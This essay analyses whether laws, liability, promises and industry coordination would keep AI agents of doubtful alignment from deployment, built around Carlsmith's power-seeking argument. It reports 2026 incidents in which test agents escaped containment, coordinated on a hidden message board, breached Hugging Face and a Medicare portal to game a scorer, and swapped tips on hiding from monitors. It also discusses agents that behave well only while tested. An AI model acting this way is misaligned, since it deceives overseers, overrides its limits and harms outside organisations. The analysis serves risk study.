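# Regulation, liability and coordination as restraints on deploying AI agents of doubtful alignment

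## The deployment premise in the power-seeking argument

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically limits what human civilisation could become. One version of this worry, the power-seeking argument, concerns AI agents, which make plans and carry them out. Money, computing resources and freedom from shutdown help with almost any objective. A capable agent with faulty objectives would therefore have reasons to seek these things, and people could permanently lose control over their future. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the argument into six premises and assigns a probability to each, so that critics can identify the premises they dispute.

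The argument only works if somebody deploys such agents. One might reply that laws, lawsuits or the companies' own restraint would prevent this. The strength of this reply depends on exactly what the argument assumes about deployment.

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems. The letters stand for three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means working out plans from a model of the world and executing them to reach objectives. Strategic awareness means that the model is good enough to show what the system would gain from, say, more computing power, or from stopping the people who want to switch it off. In shortened form, with each probability conditional on the premises before it, the argument runs:

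1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended ways, and together do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
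5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

None of the six reads "people will deploy dangerous agents". Carlsmith spreads that assumption over premises 2, 3 and 4. Premise 2 supplies the motive. Premise 3 is about the candidate, a system that would go wrong in use and still looks good to the people deciding. Premise 4 starts from systems already out in the world and concerns what they run into there. (In a three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix, the claim that somebody went ahead comes down to the single word "deployed".)

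Multiplying Carlsmith's figures for premises 2 to 4 gives about 21%, conditional on APS systems being feasible. Multiplying all six gives about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He asks readers not to put much weight on these numbers, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. But whatever the exact values, the estimate is a product, so halving one factor without changing the others would halve the total.

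Carlsmith already expects regulation, liability and public backlash to make systems of uncertain alignment less attractive. He counts this in his 40% for premise 3, and it accounts for part of the 35% probability he gives to premise 4 being false. Anyone who wants to halve his estimate by citing laws therefore has to show that legal pressure is stronger than he assumed.

### What makes an agent doubtful

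Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives rather than a lack of skill. An employee who steals from the company is misaligned in this sense, unlike one who merely gives a bad presentation. A system has practical PS-alignment (PS stands for power-seeking) if it does not seek power in misaligned ways on any of the inputs it will in fact receive. Full PS-alignment is stricter and covers every input that physics allows.

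Practical PS-alignment is the property that matters for harm, but it is hard to check because it depends on the circumstances a system will meet as well as on the system. A developer can't determine it by examining the finished product alone, and deployment will bring inputs that the tests didn't cover. In this report, a doubtful agent is an AI agent that is useful enough to deploy but whose practical PS-alignment nobody has established. It may turn out to be harmless, but the people deciding whether to use it don't know, and any outside pressure on them has to work without that knowledge.

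Carlsmith defines deployment as the point at which a system leaves development and testing and gains influence on the real world, even if only through humans who follow its advice. He treats it as a single moment for simplicity but acknowledges that it is often gradual. Public release is the familiar form. In internal deployment, a developer uses a system in the developer's own work, whether or not it later releases the system publicly. This counts as deployment under Carlsmith's definition whenever the work has effects outside the test environment.

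Carlsmith is not worried about agents that are plainly useless or disobedient, because even a reckless company would test its product and drop one that ignored instructions. If engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, people would not fly in them, so there would be no steady run of crashes. Similarly, people would not buy a house-cleaning robot that killed the cat. Failures are also expensive. He cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

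Systems pass this filter by doing well in testing, and good test results can have several causes. The agent may be aligned, it may behave well on the test inputs but on little else, or it may understand that good behaviour leads to deployment and behave well until then. Carlsmith compares the situation to a laboratory of engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and have no particular loyalty to them, but will design vaccines and win elections for anyone who sets up the right rewards. During a pandemic, some people would use the chimpanzees anyway, and those who refused would fall behind. The analogy is loaded, because chimpanzees have evolved drives that nobody chose, but it shows why deployment decisions are difficult: it is much easier to demonstrate that an agent is useful than that it is practically PS-aligned.

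### How Carlsmith models the decision

Carlsmith identifies two factors that could lead a company or government to deploy an APS system that is in fact misaligned in practice. The first is what the decision-makers believe about the system's alignment. The second is which costs and benefits they take into account, both if the system is aligned and if it isn't.

Developers' beliefs about whether a system is aligned depend on how hard they looked for evidence, how good their tools were, how closely the tests resemble real use, their past experience with alignment problems, and whether the system is deceiving them. The benefits of deployment that Carlsmith lists include profit, power, prestige, cures for diseases, the excitement of discovery, and keeping up with a competitor or getting there first. A system can provide several of these without being aligned. One that will seek power in three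 years can make money before then, and its developer may expect to catch any problems while they are small.

Carlsmith draws all this as a diagram and calls it a toy model, since real boards needn't do sums. The diagram amounts to an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the decision-makers give to misalignment. Let *A* be the benefits they expect from an aligned system, *M* the benefits they would collect even from a misaligned one, *C* the costs they would bear if it is misaligned, and *V* the value of their best alternative, such as more testing, retraining or scrapping the system. They deploy if

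(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × (*M* − *C*) > *V*

*C* includes legal, regulatory and reputational costs, along with lost sales, the decision-makers' fear for themselves and their families, and their concern for everybody else. Everything in *C* counts only in proportion to *p*. A board that puts the chance of misalignment at one in a thousand would treat a $10 billion penalty for a misalignment failure as an expected cost of at most $10 million, and a board certain that its product is aligned would give the penalty no weight.

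The diagram also has a box for costs that arise when the system is aligned, which Carlsmith does not discuss. That is reasonable for his purpose, but the box matters to a study of restraints because some restraints impose such costs. For example, a six-month wait for a licence costs the maker of a safe agent as much as the maker of a dangerous one.

### Four restraints

Competition does not always reduce safety. Carlsmith notes that drug companies also compete to be first to market without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and liability have raised minimum safety standards. He also notes that such mechanisms sometimes fall well short, as with climate change. Four of them could prevent the deployment of an agent whose alignment is in doubt.

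Regulation is law that a government makes and enforces. Liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused. Voluntary commitments are a developer's promises about its own conduct, such as a promise to withhold a model that reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. Coordination is an agreement among developers to hold back.

| Restraint | Who imposes it | When it acts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
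| Regulation | A government | Before harm (bans, licences, compulsory tests) and after it (fines, withdrawal) | Mainly permission; also beliefs, through tests, and costs, through fines |
| Liability | A court, once an injured party sues | After harm, though the prospect of damages can work earlier | Costs |
| Voluntary commitments | The developer | Before harm | Beliefs, through promised tests, and permission inside the company |
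| Coordination | Several developers jointly | Before harm | The cost of waiting, since competitors wait too |

The last column matters most for Carlsmith's model. An enforceable ban removes the option to deploy, whatever the developer believes. The deterrent effect of damages depends on the developer's own estimate of *p*, so damages restrain overconfident developers least. A company can waive its own voluntary commitment, even though the commitment looks like a ban from outside. Coordination changes *V*, because a developer loses less by holding back when its competitor is also holding back.

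### Agents that got out without a decision to deploy

The argument so far has assumed that someone decides to deploy the system. Carlsmith also allows for "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training or test environment and gains influence on the real world without anyone choosing to deploy it. He gives this case only a few lines. In 2026 several AI companies had incidents that fit the description on a small scale.

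In the best documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports their findings that 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and that 700 of the agents went on to join the attack.

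Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask about its own data. It found the connection on 20 July and announced it on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July were unaware of the board.

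The model behind most of the activity was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. So there was no release decision for a restraint to influence, then or later. (A second model that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on public release by the time the investigators reported in August.)

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that this happened during a training exercise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from government emails that a minister released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had logged the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, OpenAI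 wrote to the responsible agency's inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed the message until the following afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports, complained about the delay.

The Medicare breach did little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". Marles also thought at the time that the agents' visits to three other government sites were entirely normal, but Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company later confirmed its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state government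 websites. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. Australia was still considering whether the breach had broken its laws.

Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI, brought one incident to light. Fortune (2026) reports that they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki, where the agents had been trading tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The company acknowledged that the agents were its own. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which the company conceded that standards for disclosing such incidents were overdue.

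Information Age's report on the Australian hearing notes that misaligned agents from Anthropic have also hacked other organisations' websites. Anthropic told the hearing that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government sites. The evidence on Google is thin. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian regional news site bzh.life, says that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. Outside testers can make the same kind of mistake. OpenAI has described a test at the security firm Irregular in which a configuration error gave supposedly isolated models access to the public internet.

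Some of this behavior matches what Carlsmith means by power-seeking. His examples include breaking out of a contained environment, hacking and illicit coordination with other AI systems. The motive also fits, though it was mundane. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Carlsmith likewise expects AI systems to seek power because it is useful for other goals. But nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents tried to hold power over people, and the harm was far below a trillion dollars. It is also unclear whether the agents had enough strategic awareness to count as APS systems. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", which is also Carlsmith's term for an early and limited failure of this sort, and the term seems about right.

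The incidents do show a gap in the argument's treatment of deployment. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that unintentional deployment could lead to catastrophe even if misaligned systems were not attractive to deploy, so his six premises give a lower bound on the risk. A restraint could work perfectly on every release decision and still not prevent unintentional deployment. The last human decision before the Hugging Face attack was to run a test with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI runs such tests to find out what its models can do and what safeguards they need before deployment. In Carlsmith's model, decision-makers use that evidence to estimate *p*, and in July 2026 the attempt to gather it caused the harm.

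## The argument that restraints will hold, premise by premise

People who expect laws, lawsuits, promises or agreements to keep doubtful agents out of use needn't deny that accidents like the Hugging Face break-in happen. Their claim is about decisions. When there are serious doubts about an agent, something will stop people from using it until the doubts are gone. Critics of Carlsmith tend to make this claim in passing, but it rests on four premises:

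1. Notice: somebody notices the doubts about an agent before it can do serious harm.
2. Response: once somebody has noticed them, a restraint comes into force.
3. Reach: the restraint binds every actor able to deploy the agent, or another like it.
4. Duration: the restraint lasts until somebody has settled the doubts.

The fact or finding that brings a restraint into force, such as a failed test or a reported accident, is its trigger.

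If each premise had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 41% of the time. This figure is too low if the premises are correlated, and they are. A frightening accident, for example, is easy to notice and also makes governments act faster and for longer. Splitting any claim into stages also tends to produce a low overall probability, as Carlsmith's critics say of his six premises. And a restraint that stops most doubtful agents, but not all, still lowers the risk. The four premises are therefore more useful for finding the argument's weak points than for calculating a probability.

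Much of the debate took place in reviews of Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked. Some reviewers were superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. As a group, they were more willing than Carlsmith to accept that misaligned agents would be easier to build than aligned ones and still look attractive to deploy, but they thought it much less likely that such agents would do enormous damage. Their answers alone don't show whether they were counting on regulation, public reaction or quick repairs.

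### Noticing in time

One reason to expect early notice is the way developers train agents. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* that a helpful assistant doesn't turn into a conqueror in one step. Between the two lie many versions that grab for power clumsily, or that use small acts of violence and manipulation. The people giving feedback during training would see this and penalise it. To end up with a competent conqueror anyway, they would have to misjudge what they saw badly, and for a long time. (Garfinkel has also argued more generally that gradual progress gives warning.)

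Carlsmith accepts part of this. He agrees that weaker agents are more likely to misbehave where people can catch them, and that researchers will try to provoke bad behaviour in contained settings. He would rather see warning shots early, when they are easier to control and leave more time to work on the problem.

Garfinkel himself saw that planning weakens his argument. An agent that plans can test a bad idea in an internal simulation and discard the clumsy versions before anyone sees them. Carlsmith worries that feedback will then reward good behaviour that has the wrong motives. If an agent behaves well now in order to gain power later, rewarding the behaviour strengthens the scheming behind it. He also expects warning shots to become rarer as agents get better at predicting what their overseers will detect, whether or not alignment has improved. An agent that understands how stolen money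 would be useful may also understand that it would be caught. In that case, the period of open misbehaviour could be very short or never come.

In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), his response to the same questionnaire, Leopold Aschenbrenner found long deceptions of this kind implausible. An agent would have to seem harmless through extensive testing and then years of use, while people gave it more and more control. Many different agents would have to keep up the same pretence from the start, with many chances for one to slip or expose the rest. Carlsmith replied that he doesn't assume a conspiracy. If nobody has worked out how to align such agents, they will all be misaligned for the same reason, and each will have its own incentive to hide it.

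Aschenbrenner's reply is a fair point about whether deception could last for a decade, but it supports the notice premise less, because that premise requires somebody to notice before deployment and most of the slips he has in mind would happen after it. The agents of 2026 did misbehave clumsily enough for people to find out. But the warning has to reach somebody who can act on it, and OpenAI's leaders had not heard of the message board that one of their teams had noticed in May.

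### From doubt to restraint

Aschenbrenner thinks modern societies are far too cautious about new technology and expects them to treat AI the same way. In April 2021, American health authorities paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine for ten days after six reports of a rare blood clot among nearly seven million doses, while a new variant was spreading. No country ran human challenge trials in 2020, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. He thinks a country that did so could have started vaccinating at least six months earlier, so a simple theory of competition predicts that at least one would have tried.

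Carlsmith notes that accidents at nuclear plants helped turn the United States and other countries away from nuclear power, probably further than was good for them, and that scientists avoid cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons. He says that in 1950 he would have predicted more proliferation and use of nuclear weapons by 2021 than occurred. He can also imagine a sufficiently scary AI failure leading to bans that would otherwise be out of the question.

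The most forceful objection comes from Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, who predicts in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that people will deploy agents that don't even look safe. In one of his scenarios, a team finds its AI drawing up plans to kill everybody and retrains it until the plans stop appearing. Colleagues warn that the retraining has only hidden the problem from the team's shallow diagnostic tools, but they have little standing in the organisation, and the project goes ahead. Soares expects people to face strong social and psychological pressure to convince themselves that things are fine. Neel Nanda, another reviewer, thought that Carlsmith's account of deployment relied too much on rational cost-benefit analysis and neglected biases.

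In his replies to Soares's comments, Carlsmith says that the head of an AI company who saw literal plans for killing everybody would do far more than order a round of retraining. He is less sure that milder signs would prompt a strong reaction. He also points out that incompetence can help safety, since people are suspicious of strange technologies and overreact to small accidents, as they have with self-driving cars.

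Soares cites the world's handling of COVID-19 as evidence of incompetence, and Carlsmith agrees that it is instructive. Soares returns to the example in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), arguing that the pandemic was a warning shot for worse pandemics and that the response still fell short of what the next one would require. He considers the counterarguments that AI might need a different sort of government action and that the response depends on how senior the sensible advisers are.

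The two sides cite the same pandemic as evidence for opposite conclusions, and I think both are partly right. Governments were very cautious about approving a new vaccine and much less energetic about preparing for the next pandemic. Stopping a vaccine was easy because it already needed official permission, and an official who approved a harmful one would take the blame. Preparing for another pandemic required somebody to start something new. Whether governments treat AI as they treated vaccines or as they treated pandemic preparation depends largely on whether anybody already has the authority to block its deployment.

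Whether restraints hold also depends on how alarming the suspected misalignment looks. Aschenbrenner expects people to fight hard against an agent with plainly terrible objectives and to be relaxed about one that is slightly misaligned. He finds this reassuring because he thinks a slightly misaligned agent might run the world tolerably well. Carlsmith disagrees. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's prediction is worrying, because the agents that provoke the weakest response would still be dangerous.

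A quick response can also be the wrong one. Carlsmith's example is a developer that penalises an AI for lying and so teaches it to avoid only the lies people would detect. The public would see the company taking action, and the visible problem would go away.

### Reaching everyone who can deploy

The drug industry, Carlsmith's example of competition that doesn't lower safety standards, is good evidence for the reach premise. A company that skips the safety trials can't undercut a careful rival if neither may sell an untested drug. He adds that regulation and liability can make companies take account of harm to others that they might otherwise ignore.

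For AI, Aschenbrenner points to computing power as a natural bottleneck. Powerful systems need many chips, which a government can physically block or destroy. He suggests having the US Navy intercept shipments and, if a misaligned agent starts causing havoc, firing missiles at its data centres.

Carlsmith answers that training takes the most computing power, so a finished agent could be dangerous with a small share of the world's chips. An agent might buy computing power, steal it or talk people into providing it. The risky work may also happen inside respectable companies and government departments, where the people in charge of the chips don't recognise it as a threat or find it too politically damaging to intervene. Controlling chips therefore looks more promising for limiting who can build a powerful agent than for limiting who can run one.

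Carlsmith also expects the number of capable actors to grow unless people work to prevent it. The more of them decide independently, the more likely it is that at least one is reckless, and some will face no serious regulator or court. Developers that spend less on alignment may also have more to spend on capability, so the least careful developers could end up with the most powerful agents. He notes that responsible organisations often have more money and talent, which makes this less likely.

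A catastrophe would also hurt whoever caused it, which ought to make even selfish actors careful. Carlsmith grants this and regards it as an important difference from climate change, where the harm to each emitter is small and delayed. But each deployment may add very little to the total danger, in which case the danger builds up over many deployments. He also observes that people have often risked their lives for power, glory, their country or a scientific discovery.

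One of Soares's scenarios, which Carlsmith found easy to imagine, shows how a restraint that fails to reach one actor can stop holding back another. A state has obtained a copy of an unsafe AI and is already using it recklessly. The original developer knows that its agent is unsafe but deploys it anyway, because it decides that its own deployment would be less risky than the state's.

### Lasting until the doubts are settled

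Aschenbrenner describes how a restraint might end well. An AI gives the world a bad scare, people manage to shut it down, and a moratorium follows. During the moratorium, researchers use narrower AI systems to work out how to align the dangerous kind.

Carlsmith agrees that help from weaker systems is one of the main ways things could go well. But he doubts that the world could coordinate a moratorium on an industry that is so broad and brings so much profit and power. A moratorium would require a scare bad enough to unite governments, from an AI too weak to win, and he suspects that few systems would meet both conditions.

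Soares also sees time as the bottleneck. He expects alignment, though not extraordinarily hard, to be too hard to finish between when one team has a sufficiently capable agent and when somebody else deploys one. He thinks our civilisation can't organise the effort needed to extend that period.

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he expects years of work with agents advanced enough to teach researchers something about the real problem, rather than a single long pause. He also expects ordinary friction, such as bureaucracy and slow adoption, to delay large-scale use. For example, he says no army will put its first advanced AI in charge of the nuclear weapons. This friction is fairly reliable because none of it depends on anybody worrying about alignment, but for the same reason it may end before the doubts are settled.

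As agents become more capable, they can do more about disease or a rival army, so the pressure to use them grows along with the danger. Someone also has to decide when the doubts are settled. If a restraint was imposed because of a particular kind of bad behaviour, the obvious time to lift it is when the behaviour stops, but the agent may only have learned to hide it.

### Five technologies

Other technologies have put the same four premises to the test. The table gives a rough verdict on each.

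| Case | Notice | Response | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–20 | Failed | Held only after a second crash | Held | Held |
| US drug approval, since 1938 | Mostly held | Held | Held for the US market | Held |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Held | Held | Held | Partly held |
| Cruise's driverless cars, 2023 | Held only after an injury | Held | Held | Held |
| Carbon emissions, since 1896 | Held | Weak | Failed | Failed |

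Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. (Carlsmith's report misdates the crashes to 2017.) In both, flight-control software forced the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with American prosecutors, that two of its pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this software. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded its fleet the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later.

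Once the grounding began, it held. It covered practically the whole world, because national authorities control their own airspace and nobody can fly an airliner in secret. In the United States it lasted 20 months, until the FAA had approved new software and pilot training. The prospect of losses like Boeing's $20 billion did not prevent either crash, presumably because the people responsible thought a crash very unlikely.

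Drug approval works differently because the restraint applies before a drug is sold. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. That law let a drug through automatically if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection, normally within 60 days. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Since 1962 manufacturers have needed the FDA's explicit approval and have had to show that the drug works.

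Under this system, missing evidence is enough to trigger a response, so nobody has to be alarmed first. The law also applies to every company that wants to sell drugs in the American market, which few can afford to give up. The system is weaker at noticing danger. Regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Carlsmith's concession about drug companies is right, but it took two disasters to produce the rules behind it.

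The pause on recombinant DNA is the best precedent for the optimists, because scientists acted before anyone was hurt. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments that spliced genes from different organisms, in case the experiments created dangerous microbes. As far as is known, everyone complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched laboratory precautions to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976.

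Few laboratories could do this work and most of them depended on public grants, so a request from leading scientists was hard to ignore. Hardly any industry existed yet that could lose money. The pause ended before anybody had settled the doubts, but the precautions stayed and were relaxed later as experience proved reassuring. Carlsmith mentions a less encouraging example from the same science, gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The US government stopped funding some of this work in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017.

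Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, won permission in August 2023 to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said Cruise had at first shown it video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this.

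The department could respond quickly because it only had to suspend permits it had issued. It had no power over Cruise's cars in other states, but the company stopped driverless operations there two days later. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept operating in San Francisco throughout. That was reasonable because the doubts were about Cruise, but a regulator that doubted a method shared by every developer would have to stop all of them.

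Lack of warning was never the main problem with carbon emissions. Carlsmith recounts that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, that the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and that scientists began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, and the United States has left twice. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now roughly 60% higher than in 1990.

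Carlsmith admits that this comparison has limits, because harm from AI could be faster and easier to trace to its source. One anonymous reviewer of his report called the comparison misleading because far more actors can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. That seems right for the first years, but if the number of developers able to build them grows as Carlsmith expects, the comparison will become more accurate.

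Five hand-picked cases can't establish a success rate. For the planes, drugs and cars, a public authority already had the power to block the product, and the product had to enter territory the authority controlled. Neither condition necessarily holds for an AI agent, which people can run on a server in one country and use in another.

### When the product passes its tests

In each of these cases the danger was passive. An aircraft with a design fault doesn't behave better because an inspector is watching. The tests may be poor, or the maker may lie, but the aircraft plays no part in either. Carlsmith thinks very few familiar technologies have prepared us for one that may be trying to look safer than it is.

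He cites an early example from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from replicating too quickly. After each mutation he measured the new organism's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. Ofria then randomised the inputs to make the test harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test. Selection alone produced this result, without any understanding on the organisms' part, because those that passed the test survived.

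Volkswagen also provides a human precedent. Between 2009 and 2015 it sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during a test. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and American regulators made the cheating public in September 2015. By then about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Engineers had designed the deception, and the cars could not adapt when the researchers changed their methods, but a capable agent might. The researchers also found the problem on ordinary roads, which are the equivalent of deployment, whereas the optimists hoped to find such problems earlier.

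Good test results also create commercial pressure to deploy an agent, because an agent that does very well in testing attracts customers. After the 737 MAX crashes, by contrast, commercial and legal pressure both worked against the plane. Carlsmith considers the appeal of such agents one of the main reasons to expect that misaligned ones will be used.

Repairs to an AI agent are also harder to check than repairs to an aircraft. Boeing's engineers knew which software had pushed the nose down and could test the new version directly. A developer that retrains a misbehaving agent may have only the agent's later good behaviour as evidence that the repair worked. If the first repair fails, the developer may have little chance to try again. Carlsmith thinks an engineered virus is a better comparison than an aircraft, because a virus spreads after it escapes and becomes harder to stop.

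All this matters much less if capable agents don't tend to seek power. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel points out that it would be easy to make exploding trousers by putting gunpowder in the pockets, but that no sensible way of making trousers produces them by accident. He considers it an open question whether an AI that won't kill everybody is more like trousers that don't explode or a plane that doesn't crash. Carlsmith agreed that the outlook would be much better if power-seeking were not a natural way for such agents to fail. Garfinkel was still largely persuaded by Carlsmith's account of deployment. Its list of reasons why people might use agents they know to be misaligned changed his mind more than any other part of Carlsmith's report.

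If Carlsmith is right about how agents fail, a restraint triggered only by a failed test or an accident won't keep an agent that passes its tests from being deployed. One modelled on drug approval could, because it would require evidence of safety before deployment. But the FDA can ask for clinical trials, which measure what a drug does to patients who resemble its future users. Carlsmith expects an agent's test results to reveal much less about what it will do once people rely on it.

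## How a restraint changes the decision to deploy

Suppose a developer has finished a doubtful agent and can either deploy it now or wait, perhaps for more tests, a licence or a better version. Carlsmith sets out the factors in this choice in words and a diagram, without a formula. A simple inequality is enough to compare the restraints. The developer deploys now if

*G* > *p* × *F*

*G* is the gain over waiting, meaning what the developer expects from deploying now minus what it expects from waiting, with the penalty left out. *p* is, as before, the developer's own probability that the agent is misaligned. *F* is the penalty the developer expects to pay if the agent is misaligned, allowing for the chance that nobody notices the harm or traces it back. (In the symbols of the longer inequality in the first section, *G* is (1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × *M* − *V*, less *p* times any costs in *C* that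 aren't legal penalties. *G* therefore shifts a little with *p*, which the example below ignores.)

Take some invented round numbers. The developer gains $3 billion by not waiting and puts the probability of misalignment at 2%.

| Penalty if the agent is misaligned | Expected cost if *p* is 2% | Expected cost if *p* is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.02 billion |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
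| $150 billion | $3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $1,500 billion | $30 billion | $3 billion |

A developer that puts *p* at 2% will decide against deploying once the penalty reaches $150 billion. One that puts it at 0.2% will deploy unless the penalty exceeds $1.5 trillion. Penalties of this size soon exceed what a company owns, and laws cap fines. The figures also assume that a penalty follows every misalignment failure. If investigators would trace only half of these failures to the developer, the nominal penalty has to double, to $300 billion for the developer at 2%. Untraced failures are a realistic worry, since OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal might have stayed secret without the company's own email.

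Since a penalty counts only in proportion to *p*, it least restrains a company that has convinced itself its agent is fine, as Soares expects many to do. But a compulsory test that raises a developer's estimate of *p* from 0.2% to 2% has the same effect on the decision to deploy as multiplying the penalty by ten.

### Fear of a shared catastrophe

Tan (2025) shows in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a developer's fear of catastrophe doesn't take the place of a fine if a rival will deploy a comparable agent anyway, and that agent is just as likely to fail. The developer's owners and staff would suffer in a catastrophe, but they face the same expected harm whether it deploys or waits. That harm therefore has no effect on the decision, however large it is. Only a loss that falls on the deployer alone, such as a fine, can still deter it.

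The harm from a catastrophe cancels out of a developer's decision only if a rival would deploy anyway. If the developer could keep an agent out of the world by waiting, it would have reason to count all of that harm against deploying.

It also depends on the two agents being equally risky. A developer that thinks its own agent is safer has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This equals the cost of the catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two agents' chances of being safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost the developer $1 trillion and that it gives its own agent a 98% chance of being safe and its rival's 95%. The premium is $30 billion, ten times the gain in the example above. Because the premium grows with the size of the feared catastrophe, the developers most worried about AI could be among the hardest to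 deter, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals.

### Penalties and prohibitions

An enforceable ban works whatever the developer believes, but many prohibitions are in effect threats of a penalty. For example, a law that forbids deployment without a licence usually relies on penalties to deal with companies that deploy without one.

*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) distinguishes legal restraints by when they apply. The law can prevent an act, punish the act whether or not harm follows, or punish only when harm has occurred. In the paper's example, an act brings a person a benefit of 50 but has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty imposed only after harm deters this person only if they have at least 500 to lose, since 10% of 500 is 50. If the penalty is for the act itself and is certain to be imposed, having 50 to lose is enough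 to deter them.

The same change makes a large difference to the developer. If it is certain to be penalised for deploying without permission, the inequality becomes *G* > *S*, where *S* is the penalty for the act. A penalty above $3 billion then outweighs the gain, whether the developer's *p* is 2% or 0.2%. If it has an even chance of escaping the penalty, the penalty must exceed $6 billion. Deployment to the public is also much easier to observe than misalignment, although internal deployment may not be.

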